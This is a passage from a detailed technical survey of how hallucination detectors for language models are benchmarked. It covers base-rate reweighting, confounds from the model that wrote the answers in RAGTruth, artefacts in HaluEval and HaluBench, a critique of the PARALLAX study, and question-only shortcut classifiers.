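- several subject areas

They compared 23 existing benchmarks with this list, and none had all seven properties. The largest gaps were long documents and realistic mistakes in the training labels. Few benchmarks used retrieved documents, and those documents were short. TRIVIA+ has all seven properties, and its source texts are up to 94,000 characters long.

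The list doesn't include a realistic share of hallucinations. Chen and colleagues deliberately raised the share in TRIVIA+ to get more hallucinations from the labelling effort. They checked whether their filter had made the hallucinations easier to spot, and found that detectors' AUROC differed by at most 0.05 between answers with more and less word overlap. This suggests that the filter had little effect on how well detectors rank answers, but it doesn't show how often such answers occur in use.

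They then compared several detectors on four benchmarks. The LLM judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt and no training examples. It had the best F1 on TRIVIA+, 0.694, with precision 0.601 and recall 0.821. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.52. Mistral-7B fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training data had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+.

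Every detector did worse on long documents. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. F1 also falls when hallucinations are rarer, so part of the drop may come from a smaller share of hallucinated answers among the long documents.

The label-noise experiment tested the effect of wrong labels using four sets of labels. One set came from an LLM judge and inflated the scores of detectors similar to that judge. The researchers made the other three by changing about 15% of the human labels. One used all the dissenting labels of particular annotators, another used a random selection of dissenting labels, and the third used random flips.

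The judge's F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.680, 0.651 and 0.609 respectively when measured against these faulty test labels. Annotators probably disagree most about hard cases, which the judge often gets wrong, so changing those labels lowers its F1 only a little. Random flips also change the labels of easy cases that the judge gets right, so they probably lower its F1 more.

Faulty training labels had a smaller effect. The fine-tuned model's F1, measured on clean test labels, fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The judge with three examples in its prompt hardly changed. The results only partly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that realistic mistakes do significant harm and random ones don't. Random flips reduced the fine-tuned model's F1 as much as realistic mistakes did, but only realistic mistakes reduced its accuracy, from 0.727 to between 0.684 and 0.701. With random flips, its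 accuracy was 0.732.

### The case for balanced test sets

Balanced sets save labelling. At a 2% base rate, researchers would have to label about 25,000 answers to find 500 hallucinated ones, whereas a balanced set needs only 1,000. Niu and colleagues give the low rate of hallucination as one reason why labelling natural answers takes so much more work. Their annotators earned $25 an hour and labelled every answer at least twice.

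Including more hallucinated answers in a test set also makes the estimate of recall more precise. If a detector catches 16 of 20 hallucinated answers, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 0.56 to 0.94. If it catches 400 of 500, the interval is 0.76 to 0.83.

Recall, the false positive rate, AUROC and balanced accuracy all stay valid on a balanced set, as long as the answers in each class are typical of that class. Hobbs and Hinson relied on this when they tested the most expensive of the three models in their fact-checking system on its own. Instead of running it on all 29,320 claims in LLM-AggreFact, they sampled 2,992, with the numbers of supported and unsupported claims as close to equal as the data allowed. Their full system had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on the sample and 79.5% on all the claims.

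Choosing claims at random within each class changes only the proportion of hallucinations in the test set. Writing hallucinations specifically for the test, or keeping only the answers that detectors disagree about, also changes the kinds of answers the detector has to judge.

### Reweighting to a stated base rate

Anyone with a balanced test set can estimate precision at a different base rate by reweighting the test answers. Each hallucinated answer gets weight π / π_test, and each correct answer gets (1 − π) / (1 − π_test), where π_test is the base rate in the test set and π is the rate expected in use.

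For a balanced test set and a target hallucination rate of 2%, each hallucinated answer gets a weight of 0.04 and each correct answer a weight of 1.96. The example detector's 400 catches then count as 16 and its 50 false alarms as 98, which gives the same 14% precision as the formula.

As with the citation checkers, a lower base rate can change which detector has the highest F1. On the balanced K-FinHallu test set, Llama-3.3-70B has an F1 of 0.756 and Qwen3-8B has 0.655. If 21.9% of answers were hallucinated, as Cho and colleagues estimate for the live service, Llama's precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.36 and Qwen's from 0.85 to 0.61. Qwen would then have the higher F1, at 0.57 compared with 0.51 for Llama.

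The method assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in use. Chen and colleagues published results that allow a test of this assumption. The forecasts below reweight each detector's HaluEval error rates to the base rates of RAGTruth's question-answering test (17.8%) and TRIVIA+ (34.8%). SelfCheckGPT used GPT-4-mini.

| Detector | Precision on HaluEval | RAGTruth, forecast | RAGTruth, actual | TRIVIA+, forecast | TRIVIA+, actual |
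|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.999 | above 0.99 | 0.64 | above 0.99 | 0.58 |

Reweighting works fairly well for the judge, which wrongly flagged about 24% of the correct answers in HaluEval, 20% in RAGTruth and 29% in TRIVIA+. It fails for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model, whose false positive rates varied much more across the same three test sets. SelfCheckGPT's rates were about 10%, 77% and 47%, and the fine-tuned model's were 0.1%, 8% and 30%.

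Some of that change comes from the thresholds, which Chen and colleagues set separately on each test set to get the best F1 for these two detectors. But the detectors also ranked answers less well. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC fell from 0.908 on HaluEval to 0.584 on RAGTruth, which is not much better than guessing.

Reweighting also magnifies chance errors in the false positive rate. If a detector wrongly flags 5 of 500 correct answers, the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. With recall of 0.80 and a 2% base rate, its precision could then range from 41% to 83%.

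The target rate must also be accurate and measured for the same unit as the test. If a detector is tested on whole answers from the GPT-5 legal system, its results should be reweighted to 20.1%, the rate for answers. Using the 1.5% rate for claims instead would reduce the example detector's forecast precision from 67% to 11%.

The hallucination rate can change with the prompt, even when the model and the unit being counted stay the same. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) reports that about 16% of the sentences Llama-2-7B wrote were hallucinated with one prompt template, and between 32% and 40% with another. An operator who rewrites a chatbot's instructions would need to remeasure the rate.

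## What does a test show when the same models wrote the training and the test answers?

Developers train many detectors on labelled answers and hold some back for testing. They usually split the data by question or document, so no test question appears in training, but the same models answer both sets of questions. A detector can therefore learn patterns in those models' answers that help on the test and may not help elsewhere.

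### RAGTruth's six generators

The same six models wrote RAGTruth's training and test answers. Each model responded to all 2,965 inputs: 989 questions, 1,033 business records and 943 news articles. Niu and colleagues randomly chose 150 inputs of each kind for the test set and left the 15,090 answers to the remaining inputs for training.

The table gives the share of answers that contain a hallucination. The last column comes from *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which breaks the test portion down by generator.

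| Generator | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All answers | Test portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.2% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% | 55.8% |

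(Niu and colleagues print 48 hallucinated answers for GPT-4 on the questions, or 4.9%, but their totals only add up with 42, which gives the 4.2% here.)

On every kind of input, the four open-weight models hallucinate at least about three times as often as the two OpenAI models, so the identity of the model that wrote an answer is strong evidence about whether the answer is hallucinated. A rule that flags every answer from the open-weight models and none from the OpenAI models catches 855 of the 943 hallucinated test answers and raises 945 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.62.

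| Detector on the RAGTruth test portion | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on the training portion | 0.787 |
| GPT-4-turbo with a prompt | 0.634 |
| Flagging the four open-weight models | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.588 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo with a prompt | 0.529 |
| Flagging everything | 0.52 |

On the business descriptions, GPT-4-turbo had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%. Since 64.3% of those 900 test answers are hallucinated, it must have flagged practically all 900.

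The fine-tuned model's score of 0.787 shows only how well the detector works on new inputs of these three kinds when these six models respond to them in equal shares, with a combined hallucination rate of 34.9%. It doesn't show how well the detector would work on responses from a seventh model, or from any one of the six alone, and most operators run only one model at a time.

### What gives a generator away

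Nobody tells a detector who wrote each answer, but it can often work that out from the text.

A detector can use a model's writing style as a clue. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes a detector that scores each token from 33 measurements. One is entropy, here how uncertain a small outside model, TinyLlama, is about the next token. Itkin compared hallucinated tokens with supported ones on the same queries. Entropy was 0.295 higher on the hallucinated tokens when the two came from different generators, but only 0.090 higher when they came from the same generator. So about 70% of the apparent sign of hallucination was a difference in how the models write. For a measure of whether the sentence contradicts its source, the gap was larger within one generator (0.052) than between generators (0.002).

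Answer length is another clue. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) asked three models the same TriviaQA questions and told each to answer in one complete sentence.

| Generator | Mean length of a test answer | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.5 tokens | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7 tokens | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 tokens | 7.6% |

Fujikawa and Sato trained a separate detector for each generator, so none of their scores benefits from these differences. If they had pooled the answers, a long answer would usually have come from the 70B model and would therefore probably have been correct. In RAGTruth, longer answers tend to contain more hallucinated passages, so a detector that had learned to trust long answers from this pool would be wrong there. (How well length does as a detector in its own right is a separate matter.)

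Third, a detector can learn each generator's base rate of hallucination from the training labels. If most training answers in a certain style are labeled "hallucinated", the detector will give answers in that style high scores.

### A detector that only recognises the author

Suppose a test set has 100 answers from generator A, which hallucinates in 60% of them, and 100 from generator B, which hallucinates in 10%. A detector identifies which generator wrote each answer and uses that generator's hallucination rate as the score, so every answer from A gets 0.6 and every answer from B gets 0.1.

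There are 70 hallucinated answers and 130 correct ones, which makes 9,100 pairs.

| Hallucinated answer from | Correct answer from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 5,400 | Win |
| A | A | 2,400 | Tie |
| B | B | 900 | Tie |
| B | A | 400 | Loss |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{5{,}400 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2{,}400 + 900)}{9{,}100} = 0.77$$

The detector gives all of A's answers the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5, and the same is true of B's. Someone who runs only generator B would therefore have to flag all of the answers or none, even though an AUROC of 0.77 would look respectable in a results table.

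On real test sets, a detector can separate many hallucinated answers from correct ones by recognizing which model wrote them. In RAGTruth's test portion, 86% of the pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer come from two different models. Scoring each test answer only by its generator's hallucination rate gives an AUROC of 0.72.

The kind of input also helps. A rule can score each answer using the 18 rates in the first table, which depend on the generator and whether the input was a question, a business record or a news article. Over all 17,790 RAGTruth answers, that rule has an AUROC of 0.84 without reading any of the answers. The rates come from the same answers that the rule ranks, but with only 18 rates and so many answers, this makes little difference.

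### Scoring each generator separately

An easy remedy is to compute the AUROC separately for each generator. Rathmayr and colleagues did this for two detectors trained on RAGTruth's training set. LettuceDetect is a fine-tuned classifier that marks unsupported words. The Grounding Probe uses the activations of an "observer", a separate language model that processes the finished answer and its source without generating any text.

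| Answers from | LettuceDetect-large | Grounding Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.767 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.873 | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Average of the six | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| All answers pooled | 0.864 | 0.894 |

Both detectors clearly do more than recognise which model wrote an answer, because a detector that did only that would score 0.5 in each of the first six rows. Pooling the models' answers still adds almost 0.04 to each detector's score. LettuceDetect's pooled score of 0.864 is also a poor guide for someone running GPT-3.5, because it scores only 0.731 on that model's answers.

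Rathmayr and colleagues claim no improvement over *LUMINA* (2025), which reports an AUROC of 0.857 for a detector based on the generator's internal states. Averaging the two detectors' scores gives a pooled AUROC of 0.924, but the *LUMINA* figure comes from scoring GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 separately. On those two generators, the combined detector averages 0.865.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Grounding Probe's F1 also falls, from 0.763 on the pooled answers to about 0.40 on the answers from each of the two GPT models. Any detector would show much of that fall at a base rate near 10%, but readers can't see it from the pooled F1 alone.

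Separate scores for each model are noisier. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test answers are hallucinated, and the combined detector's 95% interval on them runs from 0.807 to 0.930. Most differences between neighbouring rows in the table are too small to interpret.

Separate scores for each generator also don't show that a detector will work on a new one. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports that its specialised detector beats its general one on all six RAGTruth generators, and concludes that the detector has learned patterns of hallucination rather than the quirks of any generator. Its scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on individual generators do show that it does more than recognise which model wrote an answer. But a detector could also do well on all six by learning the quirks of each, so the conclusion needs a test on a generator that was missing from training.

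### Leaving a generator out of training

Several studies have tested detectors on text from models left out of training. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained their probe without one generator at a time, and Itkin trained on five RAGTruth generators and tested on the sixth. Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from models other than the one used in training. *HalluPeer* trained detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews, then tested them on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) went furthest. It used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, trained on two families and tested on the third.

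| Study | What the detector reads | Effect of an unseen generator |
|---|---|---|
| Rathmayr and colleagues | An observer's activations as it reads the answer | AUROC changes by about 0.02 at most |
| Obeso and colleagues | One model's activations as it reads the answer | AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower |
| Itkin | Measurements of the text | AUROC 0.808, against 0.840 |
| *HalluPeer* | The text | F1 moves by 0.01 to 0.02 on the main task |
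| Deng and colleagues, ordinary probes | The generator's own activations | AUROC about 0.49 to 0.52, no better than guessing |

The loss is small in the first four rows because the detector's input means the same thing whichever model wrote the answer. An observer model turns any text into activations in the same way, so a pattern that the probe learned on Llama's answers is also present in the activations for GPT-4's. The ordinary probes in the last row read the activations of the model that wrote the answer, and the number at a given position in Llama's activations is unrelated to the number at that position in Qwen's.

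For each of 5,000 question-answer pairs, Deng and colleagues found the ten most similar pairs according to one model's activations, and then according to another's. The two sets of ten had only 3% to 11% of their pairs in common.

SAPLMA, one of these probes, had an AUROC of 0.870 when Fujikawa and Sato trained and tested it on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B. When Deng and colleagues trained it on Qwen and Ministral models, it had an AUROC of 0.525 on Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers. The two studies differ in other ways, but hardly enough to explain that gap. On unseen model families, plain perplexity, which needs no training, had an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 and beat every ordinary probe.

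Deng and colleagues' method, CHORD, reaches an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83 on unseen Llama and Qwen models. It relies more on how activations at different layers and tokens relate to one another than on what each value means. Training also repeatedly treats one of the training models as new and favours changes that improve detection on that model. Without this step, AUROC on the three Llama models was about 0.07 to 0.08 lower.

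Itkin's whole loss, from 0.840 to 0.808, could come from a change of measure. The 0.840 is a pooled score, while the 0.808 is the average of separate scores for six generators, from 0.781 on GPT-4 to 0.829 on Llama-2-70B. When Rathmayr and colleagues moved from pooled to separate scores, the AUROC fell by almost 0.04, even though every generator was still in the training data.

Shared inputs can also make an unseen generator's hallucinations look easier to detect than they are. All six models respond to every RAGTruth input, so removing one generator's answers from the training data leaves five other labelled answers about the same source. For example, some business records have empty fields, which several models misread as "no". A detector trained on the labels for five descriptions of such a record can use them to help judge the sixth. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore ran a version of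 the test in which no source appeared in both the training and test data. The average AUROC fell by 0.003, and the change for individual generators ranged from −0.018 to +0.013, so sharing sources hadn't affected the results much.

They couldn't remove the similarity between related models. When they left out Llama-2-13B, the 7B and 70B versions were still in the training data, and all six models date from 2023. Their result is good evidence that the probe would work on another model of that generation, but weaker evidence that it would work on one released this year. In *HalluPeer*, the new models followed the same list of error types and the same instructions, so that test changed little besides which models wrote the errors.

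### When more than the generator changes

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors across whole data sets in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*. They scored them by weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the two classes in proportion to their size. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, got 0.74 to 0.83 on the three parts of Begin, a collection of conversations based on supplied facts. On HaluEval it got 0.49 for dialogues and 0.53 for questions, where random guessing gets between 0.50 and 0.56. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, got between 0.66 and 0.84 on the same five sets.

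Critic's failure on the HaluEval dialogues is striking because it was trained on dialogue. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's answers and other models wrote Begin's, but the datasets also differ in their sources and labelling, so the change of generator may not explain the failure.

The "mirage" is a related effect. Two of the detectors flagged every response, yet they looked about as good as Critic and GPT-4 on two parts of Begin. The labels in those parts are so uneven that the two detectors' correct verdicts largely overlapped with those of Critic and GPT-4.

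*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends always training or tuning on one data set and testing on another, for example SQuAD and then RAGTruth. This is a good test of whether a detector works in general, but a poor way to measure how a new generator affects its accuracy, because the data sets differ in other ways too.

### A detector for one fixed model

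Sometimes a same-generator test is the right one. A hospital that runs one version of one open-weight model can train a probe on that model's activations, and it needs the probe's score on new questions answered by the same model. Scores on unseen generators or pooled over several generators would be irrelevant to the hospital. The first would be close to 0.5, and the second would probably be too high.

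Reports in this area can confuse a detector with the method for training one. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, describe a detector that reads the probabilities a language model assigns to the words of an answer. The same method works with eight families of language model, but each model needs its own trained detector. An operator with a different model can follow the method but still has to train and test a detector. The labelled answers came from existing sets such as RAGTruth, so someone running Llama-3.1-8B would also have to check the detector on answers that Llama-3.1-8B writes. Shapiro and colleagues note that LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth, still outperforms HALT on that set.

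The fixed-model case no longer applies after a model update. If an operator replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.3-70B on the TriviaQA questions, the hallucination rate would fall from 23.5% to 7.6% and the answers would become almost three times as long. The example detector's precision would drop from 71% to 40%, even if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. A probe on the old model's activations would probably need complete retraining. Deng and colleagues tested a change of model family, so it is still unknown how well a probe works after a minor update to the same model. A detector that uses only text would keep most of its ability to rank answers but would need a new threshold.

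*LUMINA* uses an extended RAGTruth test set with answers from Llama-3-8B, which isn't one of the six models that wrote the original answers. Testing a detector on this set after training it on the original answers can simulate an update to the model that generates the answers.

Changing the prompt also counts as an update. Mistral-Nemo-12B's hallucination rate fell from 83.6% to 12.3% when Fujikawa and Sato specified in the prompt how long its factual answers should be and how many points they should cover.

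## How much of a score comes from the way the test answers were written?

In RAGTruth, the model that wrote an answer is a strong clue to whether the answer is hallucinated. In many balanced test sets, the source of an answer determines its label completely, because the builders take correct answers from an existing question set and ask a language model to write a wrong answer to match each one.

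### How HaluEval's wrong answers came about

The best-known set of this kind is HaluEval. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write 30,000 hallucinated texts, a third of them answers to questions. For the questions, they followed these steps:

1. They took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with its right answer and supporting text from Wikipedia. One question asks which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative".
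2. They gave ChatGPT the question, the supporting text and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. The instruction described four ways to go wrong, such as contradicting the text or misunderstanding the question. It also limited the wrong answer to about five words more than the right one.
3. They repeated this with the instruction broken up into a conversation, which produced a second wrong answer.
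4. They had ChatGPT choose the more plausible of the two. For the Royal Spa Centre, the result was "Labour Party".
5. To test a model, they picked the right or the wrong answer at random and asked the model whether it was hallucinated.

HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to user requests. Human annotators found hallucinations in 19.5% of these responses, but detector studies often use only the question-answering pairs.

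### How the wording gives away the label

Both answers in the Royal Spa Centre pair are short names, but other pairs differ more in form. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) includes a HaluEval item that asks which city 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are in. The hallucinated answer is a full sentence that repeats both addresses and puts them in Albany, while HotpotQA's own answers are usually just a name or a short phrase, such as "New York City". A detector that has learned to flag full sentences would get this item right without knowing anything about the buildings.

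Choosing the more plausible candidate in step 4 doesn't solve the problem, since ChatGPT wrote both candidates.

On HaluEval's question-answering pairs, a detector that could only tell who wrote an answer would have an AUROC of 1, because no author wrote both correct and hallucinated answers.

HaluEval is hard for some detectors and easy for others. ChatGPT judged only 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly, or 76.8% when given the Wikipedia text. The Mistral-7B that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on HaluEval had an F1 of 0.996. ChatGPT had to check the facts, but the fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of examples of how each author writes.

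A detector that has learned to treat machine-like phrasing as a sign of hallucination may be useless to a chatbot's operator. A model writes all of the chatbot's answers, including the correct ones, so the detector would flag nearly all of them.

*Lost in Speech* (2026) tests this directly with two text classifiers trained on a synthetic set in which people wrote the true articles and a machine wrote the false ones. A machine then rewrote true articles, changing the style but keeping every fact. ReMBERT flagged 35% of the originals and 100% of the rewritten versions. mDeBERTa flagged 59% of the rewritten true articles and 89% of the synthetic false ones, so it was partly responding to the facts.

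Both classifiers still did well on real articles. ReMBERT's macro-F1 in Russian was 0.819 on these and 0.786 on the synthetic test. But people had written both the true and the false articles in the real set, so style no longer separated them. For a chatbot's operator, a machine has written both the true and the false text.

### A test of 22 detection methods

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure how much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from such artefacts. The study covers 22 detection methods, 12 open-weight models and six data sets, but they tested only Llama-3.3-70B with every method on every data set. They tested the other 11 models with four methods on two data sets, so the results cover about 220 of the 1,584 possible combinations.

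Hussain and Kantarcioglu class four of the data sets as pre-written, meaning the model reads answers it did not write, and RAGTruth and HaluBench as freely generated. To check for artefacts, they added a control that measures the similarity between answer texts and uses no information from inside the model.

These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
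|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | not given | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

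DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, reads how the model's activations change between its upper layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval, slightly below the control. On freely generated answers to HaluEval's questions, its AUROC fell to 0.62, a loss of about three quarters of its margin over guessing.

They conclude that most of the field's progress on these data sets is an artefact, that most established methods perform near chance, and that only DRIFT and SAPLMA consistently do better. They also describe RAGTruth as unsolved for methods that read activations.

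The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is the most useful result in the study, but it comes from one detector and one model, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how many answers they used or who labelled them. In addition, ChatGPT invented the original wrong answers on request, while the new ones are a model's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot regardless of wording.

The starting AUROC is also uncertain. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main table, 0.910 in a table of checks (95% interval 0.885 to 0.934), and 0.640 in a table about transfer between data sets. Depending on which is right, the fall is 0.34, 0.29 or 0.02. On MedHallu, the same three tables give 0.55, 0.890 and 0.401.

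### What the control measures

The control compares two texts by the words they share, with rare words counting for more:

$$\text{control score} = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(\text{wrong answer}),\ \text{tfidf}(\text{reference answer})\big)$$

The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common, as with "Labour Party" and "Conservative".

This control uses the reference answer, which no detector in use has. A detector that had it could check whether the two answers matched. A high score for this control shows that wrong answers differ from right ones, which is true of any test set, even one whose wording doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. So the 0.98 on HaluEval doesn't show that a program could find the hallucinations by reading the answers alone.

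The formula is also incomplete, because it gives one number per pair and an AUROC needs a score for each correct answer too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how they calculate that score. They must do something other than compare the correct answer with the reference. When the two are the same text, that comparison would give a score of 1, and the control would come close to a perfect AUROC on every paired set, but its AUROC on MedHallu is only 0.71.

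The paper treats a method's result as an artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's, but it doesn't apply this rule consistently. On TruthfulQA, it counts DRIFT's result as a real signal, though DRIFT is only 0.04 above the control. On MedHallu, it marks another method's result as an artefact, though that method beats the control by 0.29.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that the control scores about 0.50 on freely generated answers. Their table has no figure for RAGTruth and gives 0.77 for HaluBench, so it does not support the 0.50.

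### Are HaluBench's answers freely generated?

Ravi and colleagues built HaluBench to test Lynx, a detector they made by fine-tuning Llama-3-70B, but only 6% of its answers are ones that models gave freely. Of the 14,900 answers, 10,000 come from HaluEval and 4,000 from four question sets on finance, medicine and general reading. Half of those 4,000 are the original right answers, and the other half are right answers that GPT-4o changed subtly to make them wrong. The 900 freely given answers come from RAGTruth.

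Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 items. If they sampled at random, about 335 came from HaluEval and 30 from RAGTruth. The AUROC of 0.91 for DRIFT and SAPLMA and their average of 0.88 across the 12 models are therefore mainly results on pre-written answers. That would also explain why the control scored well above chance on HaluBench.

The Lynx results show how much the way answers are written can affect a score. Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx on 2,400 answers, half of which GPT-4o had altered in the same way. The table compares Lynx's accuracy with that of the original Llama model.

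| Part of HaluBench | Source of the wrong answers | Llama-3-70B | Lynx | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | GPT-4o altered right answers | 69.4% | 86.4% | +17.0 |
| CovidQA | GPT-4o altered right answers | 85.0% | 97.5% | +12.5 |
| FinanceBench | GPT-4o altered right answers | 72.7% | 81.4% | +8.7 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o altered right answers | 82.6% | 90.4% | +7.8 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote them on request | 87.0% | 88.4% | +1.4 |
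| RAGTruth | Models' own mistakes | 83.8% | 80.2% | −3.6 |

Training improved accuracy most where GPT-4o had written the wrong answers, but reduced it on the models' own mistakes. Of the 900 RAGTruth answers, 740 are correct, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 82.2% accurate, which is higher than Lynx's accuracy.

Lynx may have learned patterns in GPT-4o's writing, or it may have become better at spotting small factual changes, which GPT-4o was told to make. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, and on RAGTruth it depends heavily on how readily a detector flags answers. When Ravi and colleagues added 2,000 RAGTruth answers to the training data, accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 85.8%, while scores on the other parts changed little.

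### Is RAGTruth really unsolved?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table lists 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for activation variance, which measures how much the model's activations vary across ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is right, one of their methods does fairly well on the supposedly unsolved data set.

The test set was also small. It held a fifth of the 500 answers, with about 31 in the smaller class and 69 in the larger. With so few answers, a detector that guesses would score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62, so most of the differences in the RAGTruth column are noise.

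Two later studies got far better results with probes on RAGTruth. In both, a separate model read the original answers, as Llama did in *PARALLAX*. Rathmayr and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 with four different observer models. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.765 to 0.880 for three probes that read the activations of Qwen3-4B, scored separately on questions, summaries and business descriptions.

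Some of that comes from recognising the generator, but Rathmayr and colleagues' probe still averaged 0.857 when they scored each generator separately. Chance can't explain the gap either, because a probe with a true AUROC of 0.88 would nearly always score above 0.79 in a test as small as Hussain and Kantarcioglu's, and DRIFT scored 0.47. One likely reason is that DRIFT had 400 training answers, with 49,164 input numbers for each, while RAGTruth's full training portion has 15,090 answers.

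The weak results for methods that need no labelled examples are better supported. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four observers whether any part of an answer was unsupported, and the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. A similar self-assessment method in *PARALLAX* scored 0.55. But in tests by Parchiev and colleagues, a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored between 0.820 and 0.888 without any training.

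*PARALLAX* therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that scores on pre-written answers can greatly overstate how well a detector handles a model's own mistakes. DRIFT's re-run and the fine-tuned Mistral's lower score on RAGTruth than on HaluEval also suggest this. The claim that two probes reach 0.91 on freely generated answers is unsupported, because HaluBench is mostly pre-written. The claim that probes can't do well on RAGTruth is also unsupported. The near-chance scores of older methods are doubtful too. MIND scored 0.51 on RAGTruth and 0.67 on HaluBench in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's reimplementation, but averaged about 0.75 in *OpenHalDet*, where models had generated all the answers.

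### A classifier that sees only the answer

A better control is a simple classifier that is given only the answer, without the question, the source or the reference. Researchers would train it on the same labelled answers as the detector and test it on the same held-out ones. If it does about as well as the detector, the test can't show that the detector checks anything.

Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings* reports a rough version of this check for HaluBench, using a map of the data set that places answers with similar meanings close together. Hallucinated and correct answers formed separate clusters only in the part from HaluEval. This is better evidence of HaluEval's leak than the control in *PARALLAX*, because the map used no reference answers.

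Nomic's post is weaker evidence that the rest of HaluBench is clean, because Nomic wrote it with Patronus AI, the company that built HaluBench, and because a trained classifier can find patterns that don't show up on a map.

An answer-only classifier can also do better than chance for legitimate reasons. An answer that puts Paris in Germany is wrong whatever the question was, and a large language model would detect the error. The control should therefore be a simple classifier, such as one based on word counts, that contains almost no information about the world.

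### A classifier that sees only the question

Freely generated answers avoid the problem of two authors, but they allow another shortcut. A model gets some kinds of question wrong more often than others, so a detector can score well by recognising hard questions.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured this effect in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They had Llama-3-8B answer factual questions, then trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the answer would be right. The classifier represented each question with a 22.7-million-parameter language model, which is too small to store many of the answers.

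Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six data sets. On HaluEval's questions it was 0.68, higher than DRIFT's 0.62 on freely generated answers to the same questions. The comparison is loose because the generators were different, but DRIFT's remaining score may reflect little more than which questions are hard.

Seo and colleagues identify three sources of the shortcut:

- **Topic:** a model may know a lot of science and little history.
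- **Question type:** a guess at a yes/no question is right about half the time.
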